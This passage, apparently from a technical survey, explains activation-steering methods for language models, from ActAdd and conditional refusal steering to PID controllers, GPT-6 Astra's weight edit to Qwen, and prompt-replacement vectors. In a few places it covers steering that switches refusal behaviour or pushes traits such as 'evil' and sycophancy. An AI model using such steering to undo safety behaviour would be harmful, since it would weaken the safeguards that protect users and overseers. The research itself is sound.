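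### One pair, many pairs or a ready-made feature

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, showed that a direction can come from as little data as a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, ActAdd, pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, runs each through the model, and subtracts the hidden states position by position. This gives one vector per token. ActAdd multiplies these vectors by the strength and adds them at matching positions in the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vectors added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

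Turner and colleagues tested a wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. About 2% of completions contained a wedding word without steering, compared with more than 90% when the vector was added at layer 6, the best layer. The vector already worked at the first layer, and its effect faded after layer 6. They describe the middle layers as the most effective place to steer, but layer 6 is near the bottom of this model. In the sentence-copying experiments on a smaller GPT-2, vectors added at the embedding did badly. A wedding word is much easier to produce than an exact sentence, so the best layer probably depends on the task as well as the model.

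Checking whether the text mentions a wedding is also a lenient test. Turner and colleagues made single-word vectors for a range of other topics, and GPT-3.5 judged the steered text to be on topic 5 to 20% more often for every topic except "art". On LLaMA-3-8B, a model from 2024, steering lowered the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.114 to 0.108. On the older OPT model, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

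A single pair also carries the quirks of its two prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment but also in other associations. *Contrastive activation addition*, Rimsky and colleagues' method, averages over many pairs, whose texts include responses that show the behaviour. If the quirks of the pairs are independent, their contribution to the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. 100 pairs then leave about a tenth of the noise of one, but averaging doesn't reduce a flaw that all the pairs share.

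A third source of directions is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

$$h = \sum_j a_j d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is at this token (usually zero), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder doesn't capture. To hold feature $j$ at a value $c$, the software computes $h' = h + (c - a_j)\,d_j$. The sum over features resembles the sum in Steerling-8B's concept module, but the finished model doesn't use the autoencoder when it runs. The features also have no names, so someone has to work out which of them, if any, represents formality.

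These features have been disappointing as controls. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on long texts, using a language model as judge. According to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an online article about steering Llama 3.1 8B, *AxBench* found sparse autoencoders to be among the least effective methods. This may be because researchers often pick a feature for being active when the model reads about a topic, and such a feature doesn't necessarily make the model write about that topic.

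### States just before the behaviour

The same doubt applies to averaging hidden states, as an engineer who wants more emoji might do with replies full of emoji. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested whether such states make a good steering vector. They kept the intervention at $h' = h + \alpha v$ and varied only the text that the model read beforehand and the tokens whose hidden states went into $v$. The 20 target behaviours included mentioning a cat, sounding angry, refusing and talking readable nonsense. A steered reply counted as a success only if a judge model rated it as both showing the target behaviour and still readable.

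| Text the model read | Hidden states used | Average success, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 0.476 |
| Instruction and question | Mean of all tokens | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 0.248 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.198 |

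The best source of vectors is the model's state after it has read the instruction and just before it begins its answer, even though the text at that point contains no example of the behaviour. Vectors made from the emoji-filled answers alone were the worst.

Ye and colleagues then built prompts that end even closer to the point where the behaviour would appear. For the target "dog", a prompt contained an instruction to mention dogs, three answers that did so, and a fourth answer that broke off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The hidden state at the last token of these prompts gave the best vectors on all three models.

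The 0.426 in the fourth row still needs explaining, since those averages include the answer. While a model writes in an angry style, each token both records anger and prepares for more of it, so an average over the answer mixes the two. To separate them, Ye and colleagues used 16 tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has nothing left to prepare once it has answered "big" with "small". On these tasks, vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that already contained it.

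They also took a direction $u$ from the states just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vectors:

$$v_{\text{ablated}} = v - \frac{v^{\top} u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

If answer-based vectors work because they contain some of $u$, removing $u$ should weaken them. For vectors computed from the instruction, question and answer together, removing it lowered success from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors still had some effect, so having already shown the behaviour may contribute a little.

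A state just before the word "dog" also encodes the question, the chat format and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues cancel these by running the model again on the final question and the half-finished answer, without the instruction and the examples, and subtracting the resulting state from the original one. They call this *tail subtraction*. The table gives success rates for vectors made by averaging.

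| Model | Target states only | Minus opposite or neutral examples | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Changing what is subtracted triples the success rate on Gemma. A team that tried only the first option might have concluded that the model was hard to steer.

These rates are all the best found in a search over layers and strengths, so a single setting fixed in advance should give lower rates. Ye and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with layers and strengths chosen on separate questions, and states just before the behaviour still worked better than averages over answers. The three models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion weights. Ye and colleagues note that earlier work by Chen and colleagues on persona traits reached a different conclusion about source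 texts, though it covered only a few traits.

### Five hundred and twelve concepts

Most steering papers test a handful of behaviours. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted directions for 512 concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026). MIT News sorts the concepts into five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, places and personas.

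The directions come from *Recursive Feature Machines*, a method that looks for the changes in a hidden state that matter most to a predictor. It starts with hidden states from prompts that contain a concept, such as a fear of marriage, and from prompts that don't. The first step fits a predictor $f(h)$ that estimates from a hidden state whether the concept is present. The predictor is a kernel regression, which judges a new state by its similarity to the labelled ones. The second step computes the gradient $\nabla f$ at every example, which is the direction in which a small move changes the prediction fastest, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

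$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The method then uses $M$ to redefine similarity, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and refits the predictor. After several rounds it takes the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction along which the best predictor is most sensitive. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a last step points it towards the examples that contain the concept. The procedure runs separately at each layer.

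A difference of means gives every entry of the hidden state equal weight, so an entry that varies a lot for unrelated reasons can differ greatly between the two means by chance. The predictor learns to give such an entry less weight. But it only has to recognise the concept, so we still need to test whether its direction also produces the concept.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared 512 concepts on three Llama models and found the newer and larger ones more steerable. The full study includes models with 8 to 90 billion weights. Vectors derived from English prompts also steered the models in other languages, which suggests that the models represent many concepts in a form shared across languages. Adding several vectors together steered the models toward several concepts at once.

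The language result is more useful for an operator, because the shop could collect its examples in English and use the dial in German. The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Three models from one family are little evidence of a trend, and a larger model may simply stay readable under stronger steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), a follow-up, reports steering about 95% of the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier approaches managed fewer than half. Part of the small model's apparent resistance to steering was therefore due to weak vectors.

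An engineer can also steer a layer's individual *heads*, the attention sums it computes in parallel, by changing their outputs. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of long responses, for example one in verse and one in prose. They measure each head's causal contribution to the difference and steer only the heads that contribute most. On refusal, flattery and style in three models, this worked better than steering heads chosen because a classifier could read the concept from them. As with Ye and colleagues' emoji-filled answers, the places where a concept was easiest to read were not the best places to produce it.

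### Rescaling attention to chosen tokens

A control signal can also change how strongly the model draws on words already in its prompt. Suppose the shop's system prompt contains "Reply formally", and the model follows it for a few messages and then drifts. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, raise the attention that the instruction receives. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before softmax:

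$$w'_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} m_l\, e^{S_{il}}}, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} e^{B} & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the instruction} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and $w'_{ij}$ is the new attention weight. Adding $B$ to a score is the same as multiplying the token's share by $e^B$ and then scaling all the shares so that they add up to 1 again. If the instruction held a share $\psi$ of the attention, it now holds

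$$\psi' = \frac{e^{B}\psi}{e^{B}\psi + 1 - \psi}$$

If the instruction has 10% of the attention in some head, multiplying its weight by 5 ($B \approx 1.6$) raises its share to 36% after renormalization. Multiplying by 50 raises it to 85%, which leaves 15% for the customer's question and everything else. The assistant might then reply formally but not mention the parcel.

Two earlier methods also increase attention to the instruction, but in different ways. PASTA reduces attention to everything else, which has the same effect within one head as boosting the instruction. It does this only in heads that the engineer has selected through a search that takes a lot of computation. SpotLight works in all heads and boosts the instruction only when its share of attention falls below a target. As Guardieiro and colleagues write the formula, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's share by the target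 divided by the current share. After rescaling, a single application moves the share towards the target without reaching it. With a target of 30%, for example, a share of 10% rises to 25%.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. If $m$ of the instruction's rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the influence that the competing text needs in order to override the instruction by

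$$\frac{m e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule against three others, multiplying by 5 only doubles the influence needed. In a test of this prediction on a small network trained on logic puzzles, a larger $B$ meant that a disruptive piece of text had to be repeated more often to make the network break its rules. Accuracy on puzzles without the disruptive text fell from 99.6% at $B = 0$ to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$.

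On 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, InstABoost matched or beat the instruction alone, PASTA, SpotLight and the best of five hidden-state methods. Guardieiro and colleagues were testing their own method on a model from 2024, but the comparison was fairly demanding because they used validation data to pick the strongest hidden-state method separately for each task. Unlike a steering vector, InstABoost can only strengthen something that is already written in the prompt.

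### Attention weights from brain recordings

The values that rescale attention can come from any source that assigns a number to each word. *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG* (Short, Basart and Erisken, 2026) takes them from EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers used ZuCo, a dataset of recordings from people reading sentences, so they could match brain activity to individual words. They converted this activity into attention weights, giving more importance to the theta and gamma frequency bands and less to the alpha band. They fed the weights into the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, as InstABoost does, without training the model further.

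Scores on the reading-comprehension tasks rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Uneven attention of any kind might have produced gains this small by chance, so Short and colleagues also tested recordings that they had shuffled or shifted out of alignment with the words. The gains depended on the correct alignment, which is evidence that the recordings carried some information about which words mattered.

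The improvement was clearest with EEG averaged over many people reading for the same kind of task. Averaging removes most individual differences and keeps what readers have in common, which is largely their response to the text. The signal therefore probably worked as a measure of how important each word was, and simpler measures, such as how rare or surprising a word is, might work as well. The experiment shows that a frozen language model can make some use of a signal not designed for it. This is still far from a person steering a model by thought, because the readers had to read the same sentences before the model did.

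## Programs and models that set the signal

An engineer who fixes the steering strength $\alpha$ in advance has to use the same value for every customer. Suppose the furniture shop measures how formal a hidden state is before steering by its component along the formality direction, and replies sound right when this component is about 2. When one customer sends a stiff letter of complaint, the component is 1.8. When another types "hey wheres my parcel", it is 0.2. Adding 1 to both gives 2.8 and 1.2, so the first reply is too formal and the second is still too casual. Reaching 2 would take a strength of 0.2 for the first customer and 1.8 for the second.

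Hidden states also differ in length. A vector of length 5, added at right angles, turns a state of length 10 by about 27° and a state of length 50 by about 6°.

A controller can choose the steering strength for each input. Some controllers only switch steering on and off, while others repeatedly measure the hidden state and correct it.

### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) addresses this with a method named CAST, which adds a second direction, the *condition vector* $c$. Engineers extract it from contrasting examples, just as they extract the steering vector $v$. During the run, the software compares the hidden state with $c$ at one layer and steers only if the two are similar enough:

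$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shop could use a condition vector for complaints, so that only complaints get formal replies. Its engineer would have to choose the layer for the comparison, the threshold $\theta$, and whether to steer above or below the threshold. According to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the results are highly sensitive to these choices. Even when the decision to steer is correct, a flawed refusal vector may produce refusals only some of the time.

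A condition can also set the sign of $\alpha$. Language models' answers about a logical argument often depend on whether its conclusion is believable, even when the task is to say whether the conclusion follows. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) makes $\alpha$ negative when the hidden states look like those of a valid argument and positive when they don't. One version, K-CAST, sets the sign by comparing the hidden state with its nearest labelled examples. It raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

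However, this controller has an unusual advantage because it sets the sign by estimating whether the argument is valid, which is the same question the model has to answer. The gain suggests that the model's hidden states contained better information about validity than its answers reflected. It is weaker evidence that conditional steering would help on tasks where the condition doesn't reveal the answer.

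### A strength for every token

A controller can make the strength a function of the hidden state $h_t$ at each token $t$. The simplest such function is linear:

$$\alpha_t = w^{\top} h_t + b$$

Setting a component to a fixed value, as in the previous section, is a special case of the linear function. With $w = -\hat v$ and $b = 2$, the stiff letter gets a strength of 0.2 and the chatty message gets 1.8, so both end with a component of 2. Developers can also learn $w$ and $b$ from examples, for instance by training the steered model to imitate the effect of a prompt. *DIAL*'s controller uses a small network instead of the linear function.

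A controller of this kind calculates a change once and adds it. Later layers may then undo part of the change, and the controller does not check whether they did.

### Measuring and correcting

A *feedback* controller takes a new reading after each correction. Let $r_t$ be the reading at step $t$ and $e_t$ the error, which is the target minus the reading. *Proportional* control adds a fixed fraction $K_P$ of the error at each step:

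$$r_{t+1} = r_t + K_P\, e_t$$

With a target of 2, a first reading of 0.5 and a gain $K_P$ of 0.8, the error is 1.5, so the controller adds 1.2 and the reading rises to 1.7. The next error is 0.3, so the controller adds 0.24 and the reading rises to 1.94.

Now suppose that the model's own computation pulls the reading back towards casual language by 0.3 at every step. The controller stops making progress when its correction only cancels the pull:

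$$0.8\,e = 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 0.375$$

The reading therefore settles at 1.625. An *integral* term removes the remaining error by adding a fraction $K_I$ of the sum of all errors so far. While the reading is too low, this sum grows, and so does the correction. The last column of the table uses $K_I = 0.2$.

| Step | No pull, proportional only | Pull of −0.3, proportional only | Pull of −0.3, with integral term |
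|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| Eventually | 2 | 1.625 | 2 |

The integral term overshoots slightly, because the sum still contains the large early errors when the reading reaches the target. A *derivative* term responds to the change in the error since the last step, so it slows the correction when the error is shrinking fast. The three together make a PID controller, a standard design in engineering for about a century:

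$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies this design to language models, with successive layers as the steps. It treats several existing methods, including ActAdd, as proportional controllers and adds the other two terms to them. (ActAdd never reads the state of the current request, so it fits this description only if "error" means the average gap between two sets of examples.)

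*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs the loop over time instead, in a model that controls a robot. The controller computes one number and uses it to scale all the selected neurons. It includes a derivative term because abrupt changes in this number can make the robot's path oscillate. But that term also amplifies noise, because it acts on differences between successive readings, so the researchers kept all three gains low.

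### What the guarantees cover

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports a proof that PID steering reduces lasting error and overshoot compared with proportional control. A guarantee of this sort depends on how the reading responds to corrections. The worked example assumes that a correction of 1 moves the next reading by 1. Without the pull, proportional control then multiplies the error by $1 - K_P$ at each step, so the error shrinks toward zero for any gain between 0 and 2.

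If the layers in between tripled every correction, the same gain of 0.8 would multiply the error by −1.4. The reading would go from 0.5 to 4.1 to −0.94, and the error would grow each time. The integral term also needs a steady disturbance and enough steps to work, and a model has only a few dozen layers.

*LiSeCo* (2024), short for Linear Semantic Control, gets its guarantee from geometry. Suppose a linear classifier computes a rudeness score $w^{\top}h + b$ from a hidden state, and the shop wants the score to stay at or below a limit $\tau$. The smallest change that achieves this has an exact formula:

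$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\; w^{\top}h + b - \tau)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the score is 3, the limit is 1 and $w$ has length 2, the formula moves the state by a distance of 1 and the score drops to 1. A state already within the limit doesn't move. The software needs no trial and error or backward pass.

The formula for the edit guarantees only the classifier's score at the layer where the edit happens. For the reply to be polite, a straight boundary must separate rude states from polite ones, the classifier must have found that boundary, and it must still classify states correctly after steering has altered them. Later layers must also preserve the change. Only tests on the particular model can show whether these conditions hold.

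### Steering vectors from a written description

All of these controllers need a direction, and each new direction normally requires its own examples. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, to produce a steering vector from a written description of the wanted behaviour and the internal states of the model being steered. The researchers trained the system end to end on thousands of descriptions, so the hypernetwork learned from how well its vectors steered the model.

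With a hypernetwork, the shop could type "sound like a patient carpenter" without collecting any examples. Sun and colleagues report that HyperSteer beat the best existing activation-steering methods, even on descriptions it had not seen in training, and did about as well as putting the description in the prompt. Matching a prompt is a good result for activation steering, given how badly some methods did in *AxBench*. But an operator who can write the description can also put it in a prompt, which doesn't require white-box access or a second network.

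In its survey of steering methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a later method, FLAS, that replaces HyperSteer's single vector with a *velocity field*. For a given concept, a network assigns a direction and a speed to every point in hidden-state space. The software can move the state in small steps and look up a new direction after each one, so the path can bend.

### A budget for the intervention

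A controller with access to every layer could change thousands of numbers, but many of those changes would do nothing useful or would disturb other behaviour. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) chooses where to intervene under a budget $k$. Each candidate *node* pairs a place in the model with a direction and has a selection cost. The total cost of the selected nodes cannot exceed $k$, so if every node costs 1, $k$ is the maximum number of nodes.

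A second limit, $\kappa$, applies to the *energy*, the average squared size of the changes to the hidden states. If the directions have length 1, strengths of 3 and 4 at two different places give an energy of $9 + 16 = 25$. If both are applied at one place in the same direction, they add up to 7 and the energy is $7^2 = 49$.

Zhang calls an intervention a *control certificate* if it passes three tests:

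$$\frac{\lVert q - F(\beta) \rVert}{\lVert q \rVert} \le \varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{off}}(\beta) \le \delta, \qquad E(\beta) \le \kappa$$

Here $\beta$ is the list of strengths, $q$ is the wanted change in behaviour and $F(\beta)$ is the change that actually occurs. $L_{\text{off}}$ measures changes on unrelated prompts, and $E$ is the energy. The full definition adds a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid division by zero. The method uses a linear approximation of the model to propose the nodes, sets their strengths with a second calculation, and then runs the tests on the real model. A certificate covers only the tested prompts and gives no guarantee for new ones, such as the next customer's message.

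Zhang also tested a feedback controller, which adjusted one multiplier for all the nodes until a score, averaged over a batch of prompts, came close to a requested value. The table gives the number of targets the controller reached with Coverage-Driver, one of Zhang's two selection methods, and at most eight nodes.

| Task | Already within tolerance | Direction from the tested pair | Average direction from training pairs |
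|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 6 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Science and mathematics questions | 3 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Refusal | 10 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

The good results on the multiple-choice questions depend on information that a real controller wouldn't have. Each question has a twin in which the correct option and a wrong one have swapped places, and the direction in the third column comes from the difference between the hidden states of that pair. To get such a direction, an operator would have to run a version of the request that already leads to the wanted behaviour. With an average direction, the controller reached only a few more targets than it would have by doing nothing.

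Average directions sometimes had the wrong sign. Raising the multiplier moved the model steadily towards the target in four of eight runs on science and mathematics questions, and steadily away from it in the other four. The nodes transferred to new questions much better than the strengths did. With another selection method, Driver-OMP, the same nodes recovered about 99% of the wanted change when Zhang refitted the strengths to the new questions and their twins, and about 2% without refitting.

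The multiple-choice and refusal runs didn't enforce the energy limit or penalise off-target effects. The interventions for humanities questions changed next-token probabilities on 32 unrelated prompts. The average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.11 to 0.50, above Zhang's threshold of 0.001. It remains open whether a controller could reach the same targets within a strict budget.

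### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In the work so far, people chose the method and a program set the numbers. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT left both to a language model in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens, a problem noted in its documentation.

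*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Astra could write Python code and run Qwen on a batch of texts or practice problems up to 50 times. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It then computed a loop direction $u$ of length 1 from Qwen's hidden states on the two groups, the same way the shop's engineer found her formality direction.

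It then edited the output matrix $W$ of the feed-forward step in layers 15 and 19. That step multiplies each column $w_j$ of the matrix by the activity $h_j$ of one neuron and adds up the results. (In this case $h$ stands for the neurons' activity and not for the residual stream.) Astra changed 64 columns in each layer:

$$w_j \to w_j - 6\,(u^{\top} w_j)\,u$$

The edit reverses the component along $u$ by subtracting it six times; subtracting it once would only have removed it. A column that used to push the state towards looping by 1 now pushes it away by 5. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

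| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Astra's own trials on practice problems suggest that the choice of direction matters. Removing the component along $u$ from every column of the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing the component along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

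Takehi and colleagues present the result as "native" weight editing: Astra reasons about what the weights compute and rewrites them accordingly. They predict that language models will soon optimise neural networks this way. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, sets out a different reading from a group at the University of California San Diego. They argue that Astra rediscovered activation steering and combined it with well-chosen synthetic data. Part of their case is simple algebra. Every edited column changes by a multiple of $u$, so the whole edit to a layer is $u v^{\top}$, where $v$ lists those multiples, and the new output is

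$$(W + u v^{\top})\,h = W h + (v^{\top} h)\,u$$

The edited model therefore behaves exactly as if a program added $u$, scaled by $v^{\top} h$, to the residual stream at each token. This is the linear per-token controller from earlier in the section. An operator could instead leave the weights unchanged, add the same term during the run, and multiply it by an adjustable coefficient that can be lowered to zero.

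Barry's alternative to Astra's search resembles a controller even more clearly. He uses a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find a $v$ that pushes strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones, while keeping the sum of its entries' absolute values small. This takes a couple of calculations of about a minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra's trial and error. In his tests, Barry's edit using Astra's direction changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's.

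The record of Astra's work is better evidence of how it found the edit than the algebra is, since a model that understood raw weights could have arrived at the same formula. According to ZhiW, the researchers' prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, and Astra ran the model, compared examples and tested strengths. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra worked from raw weights alone only in experiments on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. The San Diego reading fits the evidence on the Qwen edit better. Astra still chose the direction, the layers and the strengths without human help, and Honnibal thinks that models from a year or two earlier would have failed.

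The two groups also differ on what can improve the edit. ZhiW reports better results from training $v$, which it calls a "sensing vector", while keeping $u$ fixed. It also found Astra's short synthetic texts substantially better than Qwen's real output as a source for $u$. Barry found a smaller advantage on MATH-500 (51.7% with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from Qwen's own traces) and none on IFEval.

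Running Astra again might give a different result. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the MIT group ran it once for each budget of model runs, and that with 25 model runs instead of 50, its edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. Others have rebuilt and retested the released edit, and it held up well.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen scored 44–52% with its thinking mode off, the model's default. If this second-hand evidence is right, an existing control setting achieves about as much as the edit.

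Steering strength may not need to vary with the input to stop loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find a different small edit to Qwen's first three layers. When Syed confined the edit to one nearly constant entry of the hidden state in each layer, it acted like a fixed steering vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked equally well. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's gradient-based edits scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's scored about 46%. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's alone.

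## How an internal signal differs from a prompt

The furniture shop could get formal replies by writing "Reply formally" in the system prompt, without a steering vector, a controller or an edit to the weights. A customer might receive the same sentence about her parcel either way, but using a prompt differs in practice from using an internal signal.

| | Written prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
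| Who can read the signal? | Anyone who sees the model's input | Only someone with white-box access, who sees a list of numbers |
| Can the model quote or weigh it? | Yes. It can repeat the instruction, or follow a competing one instead | There is no text to quote, although some models can partly detect a change |
| Does it use context? | Yes. The model interprets the words together with the rest of the input | A fixed vector adds the same numbers to every request, though a controller can vary them |
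| How finely can the shop set it? | As finely as wording allows, for example "slightly more formal" | To any value of $\alpha$, though the text may change in jumps |
| What access does it need? | Only the ability to send text | White-box access |
| How long does it act? | It enters once and stays in the context, where later tokens can attend to it | It usually enters again at every token, until the software stops adding it |

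The effects of prompts and internal signals both depend on context, but to different degrees. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on the same tasks under different instructions. In a fact-checking task, one instruction put supporting evidence first and another put refuting evidence first. The instructions changed both the evidence the models selected and their verdicts. A fixed vector's effect also depends somewhat on context, because later layers combine the vector with information from the text.

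### A prompt's effect as a change in hidden states

A prompt also changes hidden states, because attention carries information from its tokens to later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure that change by subtraction. Suppose the assistant has written a reply under the instruction "Reply formally". Software runs the finished reply through the model twice, once after the instruction and the customer's question and once after the question alone. At each token $i$ of the reply, the prompt's effect at a given layer is

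$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{prompt}} - h_i$$

where $h_i^{\text{prompt}}$ is the hidden state with the instruction and $h_i$ is the hidden state without it.

Adding $\alpha v$ at every token could reproduce this effect exactly only if $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length throughout the reply, but its length varies widely. In replies that a prompt had made sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), Heyman and Vandeputte found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. The same was true of other traits and models. In the shop's replies, the change would probably be large just before the choice between "is" and "'s" and small in the middle of a tracking number.

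Their *prompt steering replacement* (PSR) models keep the single direction but let the strength vary:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w^{\top}h + b)$$

Training sets $v$, $w$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ remains an adjustable overall strength. This is the linear per-token controller from the previous section with negative values replaced by zero, so it can leave many tokens unchanged. If $w^{\top}h + b$ is 1.5 just before "'s" and −0.7 inside the tracking number, then at $\alpha = 1$ the software adds $1.5v$ at the first position and nothing at the second.

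One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the hidden states of the steered and prompted runs. Another only makes the prompted reply more likely. For the persona and formatting tests below, Heyman and Vandeputte mostly trained on coherent replies that showed the wanted behaviour. A replacement model therefore learns mostly from replies where the prompt worked, and can outperform the prompt.

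The experiments covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, at the steering strength where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. All the trained versions in the table learned to imitate hidden states.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
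| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength adds 9 to 25 points when steering acts at one layer, but when it acts at every layer, constant strength does about as well, and better on the smallest model. Training on prompted runs and steering at all layers therefore close most of the gap between ordinary steering vectors and prompts. Varying the strength by token explains less of the gap than one might expect from the uneven $\Delta_i$.

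Formatting instructions were harder to replace. The best PSR version followed 68.7% of them on Gemma-2-2B and 62.7% on Mistral-7B, slightly more than a prompt did (66.8% and 61.8%). On Phi-3-mini it trailed the prompt by 69.0% to 72.5%, and on Gemma-2-9B by 71.9% to 85.7%. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as "include two sections", that a single direction for "sections" can't express. The two methods also work together. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised the share to between 83% and 93%, at some cost in coherence. (On two subsets of *AxBench*, all-layer PSR scored above prompting.)

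Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompt's changes to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no improvement over leaving the model unsteered. Steering at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so the hidden states there were less like the prompted ones than they were without steering. The score fell below 1 in later layers. All-layer PSR did much better, and from layer 10 onwards its states were closer to the prompted ones than the states from two differently worded sycophancy prompts were to each other.

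### Prior and evidence

Researchers can also compare a prompt and a vector by their effect on the answer, without following the hidden states. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats both as changing the model's "belief" in a concept, meaning a probability that describes how the model behaves.

Let $c$ be the concept "this assistant writes formally", $c'$ its opposite, and $x$ a series of example exchanges in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

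$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

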